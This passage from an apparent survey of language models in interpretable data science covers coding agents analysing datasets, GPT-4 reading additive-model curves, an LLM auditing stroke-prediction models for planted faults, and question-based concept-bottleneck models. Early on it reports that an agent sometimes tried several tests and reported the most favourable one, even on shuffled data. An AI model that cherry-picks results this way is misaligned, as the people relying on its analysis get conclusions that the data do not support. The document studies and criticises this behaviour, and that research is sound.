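Coding agents can now take a table and a question, choose the statistical methods, and write up a conclusion. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, including Yu and Singh, tested whether such conclusions depend on the data. They gave 11 datasets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question, to OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, which answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

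The agent analysed each dataset 100 times as it was and 100 times after the researchers had shuffled every column independently, which destroys any relationship between the columns. Both sets of runs also included changes that shouldn't affect a careful analyst, such as irrelevant extra columns, anonymous column names, or a remark that the answer is surely yes. A conclusion then had to pass two checks:

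- The Yes check requires the average answer on the real data to be reliably above 50.
- The Overlap check requires the answers on real data to differ clearly from those on shuffled data. It measures the area that the two distributions share,

$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\left(f_{\text{real}}(x), f_{\text{shuffled}}(x)\right) dx$$

which is 0 if they are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. The limit was 0.2.

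| Question | Average, shuffled | Average, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get better ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
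| Does children's reliance on social information vary with culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

Five datasets passed both checks, the schools passed only the Yes check, and five passed neither, so a "yes" was not well supported in six of the 11. The agent's average answer was already no in five of those six, but at least one run favoured yes for all 11 datasets, so the danger lies in relying on a single run. The type of change the researchers made explained only about 2.5% of the variation in the answers, which suggests that most of the variation came from rerunning the agent. Five to ten runs were enough to classify eight of the datasets, but the mortgage question needed about 100.

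The agent did respond to the strength of a pattern. Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones in which the inputs explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation. As this share rose, the agent's answers generally moved toward yes and overlapped less with its answers on shuffled data. The exceptions were two datasets where the answers correctly moved toward no, because the pattern ran opposite to the one in the question.

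The agent sometimes reported a strong relationship even on shuffled data. In some of these runs it misinterpreted statistical significance, and in others it tried several tests and based its answer on the most favourable one.

The checks show whether an answer depends on the data and is stable, but a wrong answer can pass both. Shuffling removes misleading relationships along with real ones, so an agent that was always misled by the unanimous-consent pattern would probably pass.

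Asking for the agent's confidence cannot replace the extra runs. A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeats would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual share at 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data, where a warning would have been most useful.

Human analysts disagree as well. Twenty-nine teams of researchers had already used the same data to study one of the questions, whether soccer players with darker skin get more red cards. When three data scientists scored the teams' reports on the agent's scale, 76% scored above 50, compared with 86% of the agent's runs, and the human scores varied more. Some of the instability therefore probably comes from the question and the data, and a better agent would not remove it.

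## Language models that read fitted models and flag surprises (2023–2026)

Analysts can also give a language model a fitted model instead of the data behind it. People found the asthma problem in the pneumonia model by reading its terms and noticing one that made no medical sense. That takes time and medical knowledge, and the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues watched overlooked most of the problems in the income model. Language models have learned from a lot of medical text, so several groups have tried using them for this work.

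### A curve as a line of text

Because an EBM stores each curve as a lookup table, a program can write the curve out as text without losing anything. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, a group that included Caruana, used this to connect EBMs to OpenAI's GPT-4. Their free package, *TalkToEBM*, turns the age curve of a pneumonia model into a list like this:

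`"(18.0, 50.5)": -0.467, ..., "(81.5, 85.5)": 0.29, ..., "(88.5, 106.0)": 0.503`

Being under 50 lowers the log odds of death by 0.467, and being over 88 raises them by 0.503. Two more lists give the lower and upper confidence limits for each interval.

The whole pneumonia model comes to 43,592 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was more than the 32,000 or so that GPT-4 could take in at once. The longest single curve needs only 2,345. The method therefore works through the model in pieces:

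1. Describe the dataset and the outcome to GPT-4.
2. Send one curve. Ask for its general pattern, then for anything surprising, then for a short summary.
3. Repeat this for the other curves.
4. Send all the summaries together, with a score for each input's importance, and ask for an account of the whole model.

This works because a curve in an additive model adds the same amount whatever the other inputs are, so a correct statement about one curve stays correct when GPT-4 combines it with the rest. A random forest can't be read piece by piece like this, because one tree means little by itself. Newer language models can read much longer texts, but that removes only part of the difficulty. In a test in *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a language model answered 69% of questions correctly from the printed text of a linear regression and 17% from the printed text of TabPFN,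 a neural network for tables.

The papers describe this encoding only for curves of a single input, although EBMs usually include pairwise terms too. The package also smooths away small details to save tokens, and some of those details may matter. *GAM Changer* (2021), a tool for editing additive models, shows a pneumonia model that predicts a lower risk for patients over 100 than for patients 20 years younger. In the list above, everyone from 88 to 106 shares one value. Either the model behind that list had no such dip or the simplification removed it, and GPT-4 could not have found it in either case.

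### A wrong risk for an 82-year-old

GPT-4's summary of the pneumonia model was sensible. It named age as the most important input, followed by breathing rate and blood urea nitrogen (a measure of kidney function), and noted that the model's estimates were uncertain for some ranges of heart rate and albumin (a blood protein).

When asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 looked up the right value, 0.29, converted it to a probability and answered 57.2%. Lengerich and colleagues call this correct, but the calculation leaves out the fitted model's baseline. About one in ten of these patients died, so the total score is roughly −2.20 + 0.29 = −1.91, which is a risk of 13%. GPT-4 made the same mistake when it estimated that five more years of age would raise the risk by 3.4 percentage points. With the baseline included, the rise is less than one point.

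A doctor who knew that most pneumonia patients survive would immediately reject the 57.2% figure. The error is still worrying because the model contains everything needed to avoid it, and reading one curve at a time makes it easy to forget that each curve is meaningful only as part of a sum.

### Surprises in the pneumonia model

The researchers also told GPT-4 to look out for patterns that contradict what it knows about the world, and to rank them. Its list for the pneumonia model included these:

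- The risk of death falls at heart rates of 170 to 200.
- Some albumin values are negative, which is impossible.
- The risk falls as creatinine rises above about 5, although high creatinine is a sign of failing kidneys.
- The risk drops sharply at very high sodium levels.

GPT-4 also suggested two possible causes: few patients may have had such high creatinine, or those who did may have received more aggressive treatment, the same effect that made asthma look protective. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, report that one clinician rated the creatinine answer as accurate and potentially useful. Neither paper checks the suggested causes against patient records.

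Other entries are weaker. In one, the supposed surprise is that risk falls as blood pressure rises, but very low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in hospital patients, as Lengerich and colleagues point out about a different answer. The albumin entry mentions a rise in risk "up to about 2.1", which could mean a jump at 1.5, the gradual rise after it, or the effect of missing values entered as zero.

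Neither of the paper's two rankings mentions asthma. Every entry concerns a continuous measurement, so the researchers may not have asked GPT-4 about the yes-or-no inputs. Either way, the paper doesn't show that GPT-4 would have caught the best-known fault in these data. If GPT-4 had caught it, the result would still be hard to interpret, because GPT-4 may well have read about the asthma case during training.

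The paper gives only suspected causes and general advice to correct the data, the model or the way the hospital treats people, not the repairs mentioned in its title. *GAM Changer* gives a more concrete example of a repair. Its pneumonia model had a sudden jump in risk between ages 86 and 87. A user can select the range from 81 to 87 and have the tool draw a straight line across it, so that risk rises gradually. The user still has to decide whether a straight line is closer to the truth. XGBoost and a random forest had learned the same jump from the data, but it is harder to notice in those models.

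### Does GPT-4 read the curve or remember the subject?

A language model can produce a plausible list of surprises without a fitted model to read. Lengerich and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the instructions for the pneumonia task but left out the curves. It returned five surprises, each with a score and an explanation, including that smokers die less often than non-smokers. GPT-4, given the same request, pointed out that it had no graph to interpret.

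Language models can invent causes just as easily. The *TalkToEBM* page shows GPT-4 describing a model of the Spaceship Titanic, a practice dataset about imaginary passengers, some of whom an accident sends to another dimension. Passengers from Earth were less likely to disappear, and GPT-4 suggested that this might reflect "more effective protective measures", although the data are made up and the pattern has no real cause.

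Bordt and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 read fitted curves, using 31 curves from six datasets. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly, recognised 11 of 12 curves that only rise or only fall, and found the largest jump in 27 of 31. GPT-3.5 got 3, 2 and 9 right on the same tasks. GPT-4 also wrongly described 9 of 50 other curves as only rising or only falling, though most of those nine nearly were.

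To test whether GPT-4 relied on the curves, Bordt and colleagues altered some of them. In a model of survival on the *Titanic*, they swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 reported that being male improved the chance of survival and called this counterintuitive. They also inverted a model of iris flowers so that *Iris setosa*, which has short petals, appeared to have long ones. GPT-4 again described the altered model, but in the passage they quote, it only recommended further validation and did not object to the long petals. GPT-4 could follow a curve that contradicted known facts, but it did not always flag the contradiction. Bordt and colleagues advise treating its answers as hypotheses for experts to verify.

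The iris data were a demanding choice because GPT-4 has memorised them. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) found in *Elephants Never Forget* that it could write out the whole dataset and had also memorised much of the diabetes data on which Tan and colleagues tested FIGS. When they asked language models to predict outcomes from a few examples, small changes to the numbers and labels lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points on memorised datasets and made no difference on new ones. A language model that seems to discover something in a famous dataset may therefore be recalling it. The pneumonia records have never been public, so GPT-4 can't have memorised them, but it could have learned from the papers about them.

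### Thirty-two stroke models

These examples don't show how many faults a language model misses, because nobody knows how many a real model contains. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, therefore planted the faults themselves. Their auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (2026), could only write code that sent made-up patients to a model and received the predicted log odds. Unlike GPT-4 in TalkToEBM, it did not read any curves, and it queried EBMs in the same way as neural networks.

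The models came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model on patients who joined by March 1995, using 25 facts recorded at the start, and kept the 7,686 later patients for testing. Each kind had one version for death within six months and another for death or dependency, which made eight clean models. From each of these they made three flawed copies, with one fault in each:

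- a subgroup whose risk is too low, such as people aged 80 or over with one particular type of stroke
- a reversed risk factor, such as an irregular heartbeat that lowers the predicted risk of death
- a sudden step, such as a risk that drops for everyone over 78

The subgroup and step faults changed the log odds by 1.0, enough to lower a 20% risk to 8% or raise it to 40%. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times in separate sessions and was not told which were flawed. The prompt asked for problems of these three kinds but did not mention that any faults had been planted. Each audit had to produce a formula that imitated the model, a list of problems, and a list of relationships that a doctor would not expect. A program then graded the answers by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed before the first audit.

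GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68 of those. An audit typically took 16 minutes. The three audits of each model either all found the fault or all missed it, so the result is effectively 23 of 24 faults found, with a confidence interval from 80% to 99%.

The fault GPT-6 Astra missed was in a logistic regression, where Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder (trouble judging where things are). This reversal was the smallest, at 0.29 log odds, and would appear in the printed formula as a single weight with the wrong sign. GPT-6 Astra's formulas for the logistic regressions were almost perfect on average, so it may have measured the negative effect without recognising it as an error.

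Liu and Yang wrote a script for comparison that found all 24 faults, also using only queries. The script had an unfair advantage because they knew what kinds of fault to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to devise its own search and supply the medical knowledge.

### Why boosting machines drew the most complaints

The audits also reported a great many other problems, and the number depended heavily on the kind of model.

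| Model | AUC, death or dependency | AUC, death | $R^2$ of the imitation | Problems per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.995 | 1.5 |
| EBM | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.990 | 22.5 |
| Boosted trees | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.977 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.941 | 4.1 |

EBMs had 15 times as many reported problems as logistic regressions that predicted equally well, because EBM curves have steps. An EBM adds up small trees, so its age curve is flat within each interval and jumps to a new value at the next. Boosted trees also produce stepped curves, whereas the logistic regressions used smooth curves for age, blood pressure and time since the stroke. The prompt included an instruction to report abrupt steps without a clinical basis, and nearly every step fits that description. Steps made up 81% of all reported problems.

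Most of them were tiny. To pass the preset check, a reported step or subgroup effect had to amount to at least 0.25 log odds on average, and a supposedly reversed risk factor had to be reversed on average. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed, when Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. They then sorted the failures:

| Why the report failed | Reports |
|---|---|
| Present in the model, but too small | 412 |
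| True for some patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

Of the reports checked, 15% described something that was not in the model. Nearly all the reports in the top row were of steps in EBMs and boosted trees. The median step was 0.15 in log-odds, which moves a 20% risk to about 22.5%, too small a change for any doctor to alter a treatment. These steps were in the models, but someone would still have to sort through the reports.

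Someone who opens the EBM itself sees the same stairs with error bars, which GPT-6 Astra's queries did not return. Error bars don't settle whether a pattern is real, though, because they come from refitting the model to random samples of the same patients, and those samples can share an error. In an earlier experiment on simulated patients, Liu and Yang (2026, *Computation, not weight access*) trained three neural networks on resamples of one group, and all three learned interactions that were absent from the formula that generated the data.

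Clean models, which had no planted fault, were the hardest to judge. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. The first problem it listed passed the check in only 6 of the audits, and in 11 it wasn't in the model. When there was a planted fault, GPT-6 Astra nearly always listed it first, but a problem's position at the top of the list isn't evidence that it is real.

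### From the model to the patients

GPT-6 Astra flagged 601 relationships in the eight clean models as unexpected. Liu and Yang tested each on the later patients. They counted a relationship as holding if its effect, in a regression that also included the 25 inputs, had the predicted direction and a confidence interval that excluded zero. For comparison, they also tested random pairs of inputs, the strongest interactions inside the models, and the strongest effects that a simple program, the regression scan, found in the original patients' records. They then repeated the comparison using only relationships that already held in the original patients.

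| Source | Held in later patients | Held, after a check on the original patients |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 35 of 348 (10%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| Random pairs | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

The 33% and 30% are a fairer comparison than the scan's 28% and the 11%, because the 28% comes from a shorter list of only the scan's strongest candidates. The difference between 33% and 30% could easily be due to chance. Several models of the same outcome often yielded the same relationship. When each relationship is counted only once, 19 of GPT-6 Astra's held, and the scan had also found 16 of those. In more than five years of trial data, GPT-6 Astra therefore found three relationships that held and that the scan, a simple program, had missed.

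GPT-6 Astra also estimated how likely each relationship was to hold. Its estimates had an AUC of 0.66 for separating relationships that held from those that didn't, so they were only slightly useful.

GPT-6 Astra's formulas described the models very well despite the low success rate. Across all 32, they had an average $R^2$ of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a standard additive surrogate. A flexible model learns noise along with real effects, so an accurate description of it includes the noise.

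Describing a model, finding its faults and learning about patients are therefore separate tasks that need separate checks. A program can check the description by comparing the formula with the model's predictions, and it can check each reported fault by querying the model again. Neither check requires outcome data, but checking a claim about patients requires records of other patients.

### Reading the weights, and repairing them

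In the simulated experiment, Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra a calculator and either a network's weights or only its predictions. It recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and was equally accurate with and without the weights. When it had to read the weights without a calculator, it could handle networks of 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457.

In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) also tested a language model without a calculator, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It read small networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans against four written rules, and it named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. But it cleared only two of the five networks without flaws unless the researchers forced a verdict. GPT-6 Astra had similarly found something wrong with most clean stroke models. Testing the networks against the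 written rules detected every flaw.

Weights matter more for repairs. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed all 16 of the networks it had diagnosed, typically by changing three numbers. In the simulated experiment, GPT-6 Astra had the harder task of raising one subgroup's log odds by 1.6 without changing anyone else's. With the calculator, it raised them by about 1.5 but shifted the other patients' log odds by an average of 0.2. A short script did slightly better. In an EBM, a user can repair a wrong curve by redrawing it, without changing the others.

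### Can queries replace transparency?

One of the main arguments for transparent models is that people can find errors like the asthma pattern before a hospital acts on them. The stroke audits weaken this argument, because a language model found nearly every planted fault in neural networks and boosted trees, and an audit like this would not require the vendor to reveal the model's inner workings. A hospital could also correct some faults by adjusting the model's output. If the predicted log odds are 1.0 too low for a subgroup, software can add 1.0 for each patient in it. But that requires knowing exactly who belongs to the subgroup, and Liu and Yang counted a subgroup as found if at least half of all the patients in the reported and true subgroups combined were in both.

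The faults were also large, and the prompt named all three kinds. Liu and Yang acknowledge that the test doesn't show what GPT-6 Astra would find without that hint. Real errors can be stranger, as in the pneumonia data, where someone had entered every normal heart rate as zero. Queries might have revealed an odd curve, but not that the records contained no normal heart rates.

The audits also don't make a black box readable. GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the standard surrogate, and few doctors could follow either. An EBM with 25 inputs and up to ten pairs of inputs has at most 35 terms. Its curves can be jagged, but they show the model itself rather than an approximation of it.

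On these data, a hospital would also gain nothing by choosing a black box and then auditing it. All eight clean models had AUCs between 0.789 and 0.794, and the logistic regressions and EBMs were at the top of that range. Queries are most valuable when the hospital can't choose an interpretable model, as with a commercial model that returns only its predictions.

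## Models whose features are questions put to a language model (2024–2026)

The stroke models that Liu and Yang audited predict only from facts that doctors entered in a form. Hospitals know much more about their patients than their forms record. A doctor's note may mention that a patient drinks heavily or has no follow-up appointment, but a model limited to tables can't use that information. A language model can turn the notes into table columns by answering yes-or-no questions about them, and a short formula can then use the answers as inputs.

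Such a formula is a concept bottleneck, a model that can predict only through a set of named features, or concepts, that people understand. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 for models whose concepts people had to label by hand. (Other researchers have since built bottlenecks into language models themselves.) In the text version, each concept is a question such as "Does the note describe an elderly patient?", and logistic regression usually combines the answers:

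$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\theta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k\,\phi_k(x)\right)$$

Here $\phi_k(x)$ is the language model's answer to question $k$ about text $x$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each $\theta_k$ is a weight, $\theta_0$ is the baseline, and $\sigma$ converts log odds to a probability. An invented model of who will return to hospital might treat one patient like this:

| Question about the note | Weight | Answer | Contribution |
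|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | | −1.5 |
| Does it describe an elderly patient? | +0.5 | Yes | +0.5 |
| Does it mention a history of drug use? | +0.8 | No | 0 |
| Does it list more than ten medicines? | +0.4 | Yes | +0.4 |
| Does it mention a scheduled follow-up appointment? | −0.6 | Yes | −0.6 |
| Total | | | −1.2 |

A total of −1.2 corresponds to a 23% risk. If the language model had overlooked the appointment, the total would have been −0.6 and the risk 35%. A doctor can compare the four answers with the note, correct a wrong one and redo the sum.

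The language model that computes each feature is still a black box, so the doctor can see that an answer is wrong but not why the model gave it. But the PECARN rules also depend on judgments that nobody can trace, such as whether a child's abdomen is tender. Their developers tested these judgments by comparing doctors' answers, and a hospital can test a language model's answers in the same way.

### What wrong answers do to the weights

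Wrong answers from the language model can distort the meaning of a model's weights even when the model's predictions are useful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients use drugs, and the language model answers correctly for 90% of users and 90% of non-users. It marks 90 users and 90 non-users as using drugs, so half of its "yes" answers are wrong. If 30% of users and 10% of non-users return to hospital, 20% of the marked patients return, compared with about 10% of the rest. Drug use raises the return rate by 20 percentage points, but in the model's data it appears to raise it by only about 10.

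Errors that follow a pattern can be worse. If the language model is more likely to output "yes" when a note is long, and sicker patients have longer notes, the weight for drug use will partly reflect note length.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong scientific conclusions. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, such as identifying the ideology of a political text. They then used the labels in regressions to test 2,361 hypotheses. The conclusion about statistical significance was wrong for about 31% of the hypotheses with the best models and about half with the smallest. Missed effects were more common than false ones.

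A dishonest researcher could have chosen among the models and a few paraphrases of the prompt to produce a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect. Wording the prompt carefully does little to protect honest researchers, because the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of error, compared with 21% for the task. Results close to the threshold for significance were the most likely to be wrong.

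Baumann and colleagues found that human labels protected best against false positives. Regressions on only 100 human labels had a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and machine labels without a correction. Statistical corrections that use the human labels also controlled false positives, but they raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

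A hospital that wants to interpret its weights should therefore have clinicians answer each question for a random sample of notes, and reword or drop the questions that the language model gets wrong too often. Questions that seem easy need this check too, because the risk of a wrong conclusion was unrelated to how well human labellers agreed.

### Predicting brain activity with 29 questions

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, used a long list of answers in place of an ordinary embedding. They call the method QA-Emb. Like the earlier work with Aug-Linear, it predicts brain activity while people listen to stories:

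1. Prompt GPT-4 for questions that might matter to the brain. Six prompts, some of which included examples from the stories, produced 674 questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?"
2. At each word of a story, have two smaller language models answer every question about the ten most recent words.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts each listener's brain activity from the answers.
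4. To shorten the list, refit with a penalty that sets the weights of the less useful questions to zero.

The tests used scans of three people who had each listened to more than 20 hours of stories. Predicted and measured activity had an average correlation of 0.116. That was 5% higher than with BERT embeddings and 7% lower than with the best of several LLaMA models, which are larger. The older interpretable method, Eng1000, describes each word by how often it occurs near 985 other words. Benara and colleagues report an average improvement of 26% over it, although the averages in one of their tables, 0.114 and 0.097, differ by only 18%. For one listener, the correlation was 0.122 with just 29 questions, compared with 0.118 with all 985 Eng1000 features.

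The training stories contain about 154,000 ten-word passages, so a language model has to give more than 100 million answers to cover all 674 questions. To reduce the computation, Benara and colleagues trained a small model related to BERT to answer all the questions about a passage in one step. This distilled model gave the same answer as the larger model 88.5% of the time, and the average correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.111.

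More than one answer in ten changed, but the predictions were almost as good because each one uses many questions and passages. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the individual answers are right. Benara and colleagues checked the answers separately on 54 labelled datasets. Accuracy was fairly high on average but close to chance for the question "Is the input about math research?", because the language models also answered yes for texts from other fields that contained a lot of numbers.

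The method was also much weaker at finding documents. On a scale where 1 means the right document always comes first, it scored 0.45 with 2,000 questions, while BM-25, an old word-matching formula, scored 0.77. Together they scored 0.80.

### Do the questions explain the brain?

Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) reduced 606 questions to 35 in a follow-up, *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*. The resulting model beat Eng1000 by 13.9%. On eight listeners, five of whom played no part in choosing the questions, it also beat a model based on LLaMA embeddings by an average of 12.0%. With only 75 minutes of training data, its lead over the best baseline grew to 43.4%.

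In *Open reviews* (2026), a reviewer who liked the paper overall questioned the comparison with LLaMA. LLaMA had also seen only ten words at a time, though it can use much longer passages. It was clearly better than the questions for one of the three main listeners, and for another the questions no longer did better when the analysis used every voxel instead of a compressed version of the scans. The reviewer also asked for a model with 35 features taken from LLaMA's embeddings. If that model did equally well with little data, the questions' advantage would come from their small number rather than their readability. The 43.4% improvement is small in absolute terms, since the correlations seem to have risen from about 0.015 to 0.025.

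The questions did less well on recordings from electrodes placed on the brain. Singh and colleagues report that their model roughly matched one based on GPT-2 on these recordings, but their model also used features of the sound. The reviewer pointed out that a model using only the questions was among the weakest.

Another objection is that the 35 answers could be mixed into 35 new combinations that predict equally well but have completely different weights. A large weight for "Does the input describe a journey?" shows that a region's activity rises and falls with journeys in the stories, but not that the region represents journeys. To test the weights, Singh and colleagues wrote new stories in which each paragraph emphasised one question, and scanned one listener again. For 33 of the 35 questions, the response across the brain correlated positively with the weights. The average correlation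 was 0.16, or 0.43 in the 1% of voxels that the model predicted best. The weights therefore carry over to new stories to some extent, but this doesn't show that they are the best description of what those regions do.

### Searching for questions one at a time

QA-Emb starts with a long list of questions and prunes it, so a question that nobody thought of can never enter the model. Lengthening the list raises the cost, because the language model has to answer every question for every text. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, therefore look for new questions during fitting. Their method, BC-LLM, estimates a probability distribution over sets of questions: given the data, how probable is it that this set is the right one? There are infinitely many possible sets, so it draws samples by changing one question at a time:

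1. Have a language model list short phrases that describe each text, such as "chronic kidney disease". Use the most predictive phrases to write a first set of, say, four questions.
2. Remove one question and pick a random half of the texts. In that half, find the phrases that best predict whatever the other three questions leave unexplained.
3. Show these phrases to the language model and ask for about ten replacement questions, such as "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
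4. Have the language model answer the new questions for every text.
5. Pick one candidate at random, favouring those that predict the other half of the texts well, and accept or reject it.
6. Do the same for the next question, and go round the whole set about five times.

The acceptance step corrects for bad proposals. In the simpler version with one candidate, the probability of accepting it is

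$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y_{\text{rest}} \mid y_S, c')}{p(y_{\text{rest}} \mid y_S, c)}\right\}$$

where $c$ is the current set of questions, $c'$ is the set with the replacement, $y_S$ are the outcomes in the half that guided the proposal, and $y_{\text{rest}}$ are the outcomes in the other half. If the new set makes the outcomes in the other half more probable, BC-LLM always accepts it. If it makes them a tenth as probable, BC-LLM accepts it one time in ten. It sometimes accepts a worse set on purpose, because the aim is to visit each set as often as its probability warrants, and not just to find the best one.

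The formula comes from a standard sampling rule, Metropolis–Hastings, which accepts a proposal with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(c' \mid y)\,Q(c)}{p(c \mid y)\,Q(c')}\right\}$$

where $Q$ is the probability of proposing a set. By Bayes' rule, $p(c \mid y)$ is proportional to $p(c)\,p(y_S \mid c)\,p(y_{\text{rest}} \mid y_S, c)$. If the language model combines its prior knowledge with the first half of the data as Bayes' rule prescribes, $Q(c)$ is proportional to $p(c)\,p(y_S \mid c)$. Those factors cancel and leave the first formula.

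This is also why the data must be split. If the language model were given all the outcomes before proposing, the terms in the ratio would cancel to 1, and BC-LLM would accept every proposal, however bad. If it were given none, the check would still work, but most proposals would be irrelevant and the search would be slow.

Feng and colleagues prove that, as the number of texts grows, the sampler's long-run distribution concentrates on the sets of questions that predict best, even though language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. The theorem requires some technical conditions and describes a sampler that runs indefinitely, so it does not guarantee that five rounds are enough.

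### Birds, simulated patients and heart failure

Feng and colleagues first tested BC-LLM on photographs, with 37 tasks that each required distinguishing the species in one family of birds. They used GPT-4o mini without telling it that the labels were species. BC-LLM classified 68.0% of the birds correctly, compared with 66.4% for ResNet, an image network, and 65.8% for a bottleneck that chose among 312 features labelled by people. These differences are well within the margins of error, and ResNet was a fairly weak baseline because only its last layer had been retrained on small sets of photographs.

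The second test used real patient notes with simulated outcomes. A formula generated each outcome from five facts: whether the note mentioned alcohol, smoking or drugs, and whether it implied that the patient was unemployed or retired. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model given the correct questions. This shows that the search can find the right questions when they exist, but real outcomes rarely come from a short formula of yes-or-no answers.

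The clinical test started with a hospital's existing model, which used laboratory results and similar data to predict which heart-failure patients would return. Feng and colleagues added four questions about the notes, fitted the new model to 1,000 patients and tested it on 500 others. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.64, while other ways of using the notes scored between 0.52 and 0.59. The confidence interval for the new model's AUC is 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement could be due to chance. The comparison also didn't include a black box that predicted directly from the notes.

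The fitted models give each question a probability of belonging in the set:

| Does the note mention… | Share of sampled sets |
|---|---|
| a history of drug use | 0.76 |
| a complex medical history | 0.59 |
| hypertension | 0.47 |
| uncontrolled diabetes | 0.41 |
| scheduled follow-up appointments | 0.29 |
| substance dependence | 0.06 |

These shares are rough. They all match counts out of 17, which suggests only 17 samples. The low figure for substance dependence also does not mean it is irrelevant, because similar questions compete for the same place and "a history of drug use" largely overlaps with it.

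Four clinicians rated how relevant the questions were to readmission, without knowing which method had produced them. BC-LLM's questions averaged 2.5 out of 3, and those of the other methods, including the hospital's original inputs, averaged 2.1 or less. The clinicians also liked that some questions suggested actions the hospital could take, such as scheduling follow-up appointments. But, as with asthma, the records may not show what would happen if the hospital changed its care.

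BC-LLM is harder to read as a whole because it accounts for uncertainty by averaging the predictions of all the sampled models, each with its own four questions and weights. A doctor can follow any one of these models, but would have to work through all of them to reproduce the final prediction. A hospital could use just one, but would lose any accuracy the averaging adds.

### Hidden hints and missing concepts

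BC-LLM lets the language model answer with a probability when it is unsure. The model answered 0.5 when asked whether a photograph of a dog in rainbow-coloured wings showed vibrant feathers, and explained that the wings had no actual feathers. A person who sees such an answer knows to look more closely.

Values between 0 and 1 can also leak information about the label. A person who is asked whether a bird has a gray breast will say no if the breast is blue. A system that scores similarity might return 0.2 because the bird has a gray head. The formula can then use the 0.2 to recognise the species, and a reader will think the formula is relying on the breast. The risk is greatest when developers train the concept scores and the final prediction together, because any hint about the label then improves the training result. BC-LLM mainly uses yes-or-no answers and never trains the language model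 on the outcomes. These precautions can reduce accuracy. Accuracy on the birds was only 55.5% when a language model had to explicitly answer 370 questions from an earlier method that used graded scores.

Leaving out an important concept is harder to notice. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. Going underground shortens both distances, which the traveller cannot explain without the concept of depth.

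Their test looks for such contradictions. It trains a black box on the same task and uses a sparse autoencoder, the tool behind HypotheSAEs, to extract unnamed features from the embeddings. Two known concepts and a hidden feature are "frustrated" if

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_1 S_2)$$

where $Z_{12}$ is the similarity between the two known concepts, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are their similarities to the hidden feature. For the traveller, $Z_{12}$ is negative because the two distances oppose each other. Depth reduces both, so $S_1$ and $S_2$ are negative and their product is positive. The similarities give more weight to directions that affect the black box's predictions. In 50 simulations of each world, this measure was reliably higher for a round Earth than for a flat one, and an ordinary measure of similarity could not tell them apart.

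The test detects a missing concept only when it produces a contradiction. Depth was also missing from the flat-Earth model and affected the answer, but it produced no contradiction. Running the test also requires someone to train a black box and then work out what the hidden feature means.

### Revising the questions after mistakes

*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) uses a simpler search than BC-LLM. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, writes ten yes-or-no features and checks each text for all ten in a single call. Logistic regression combines the answers. Claude then receives the regression's mistakes and how much accuracy drops without each feature, and replaces the least useful features. The program keeps a new set only if it does better in cross-validation. The table shows the percentage of test cases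 that each method classified correctly.

| Task | Word counts | First ten features | Revised features | Claude asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
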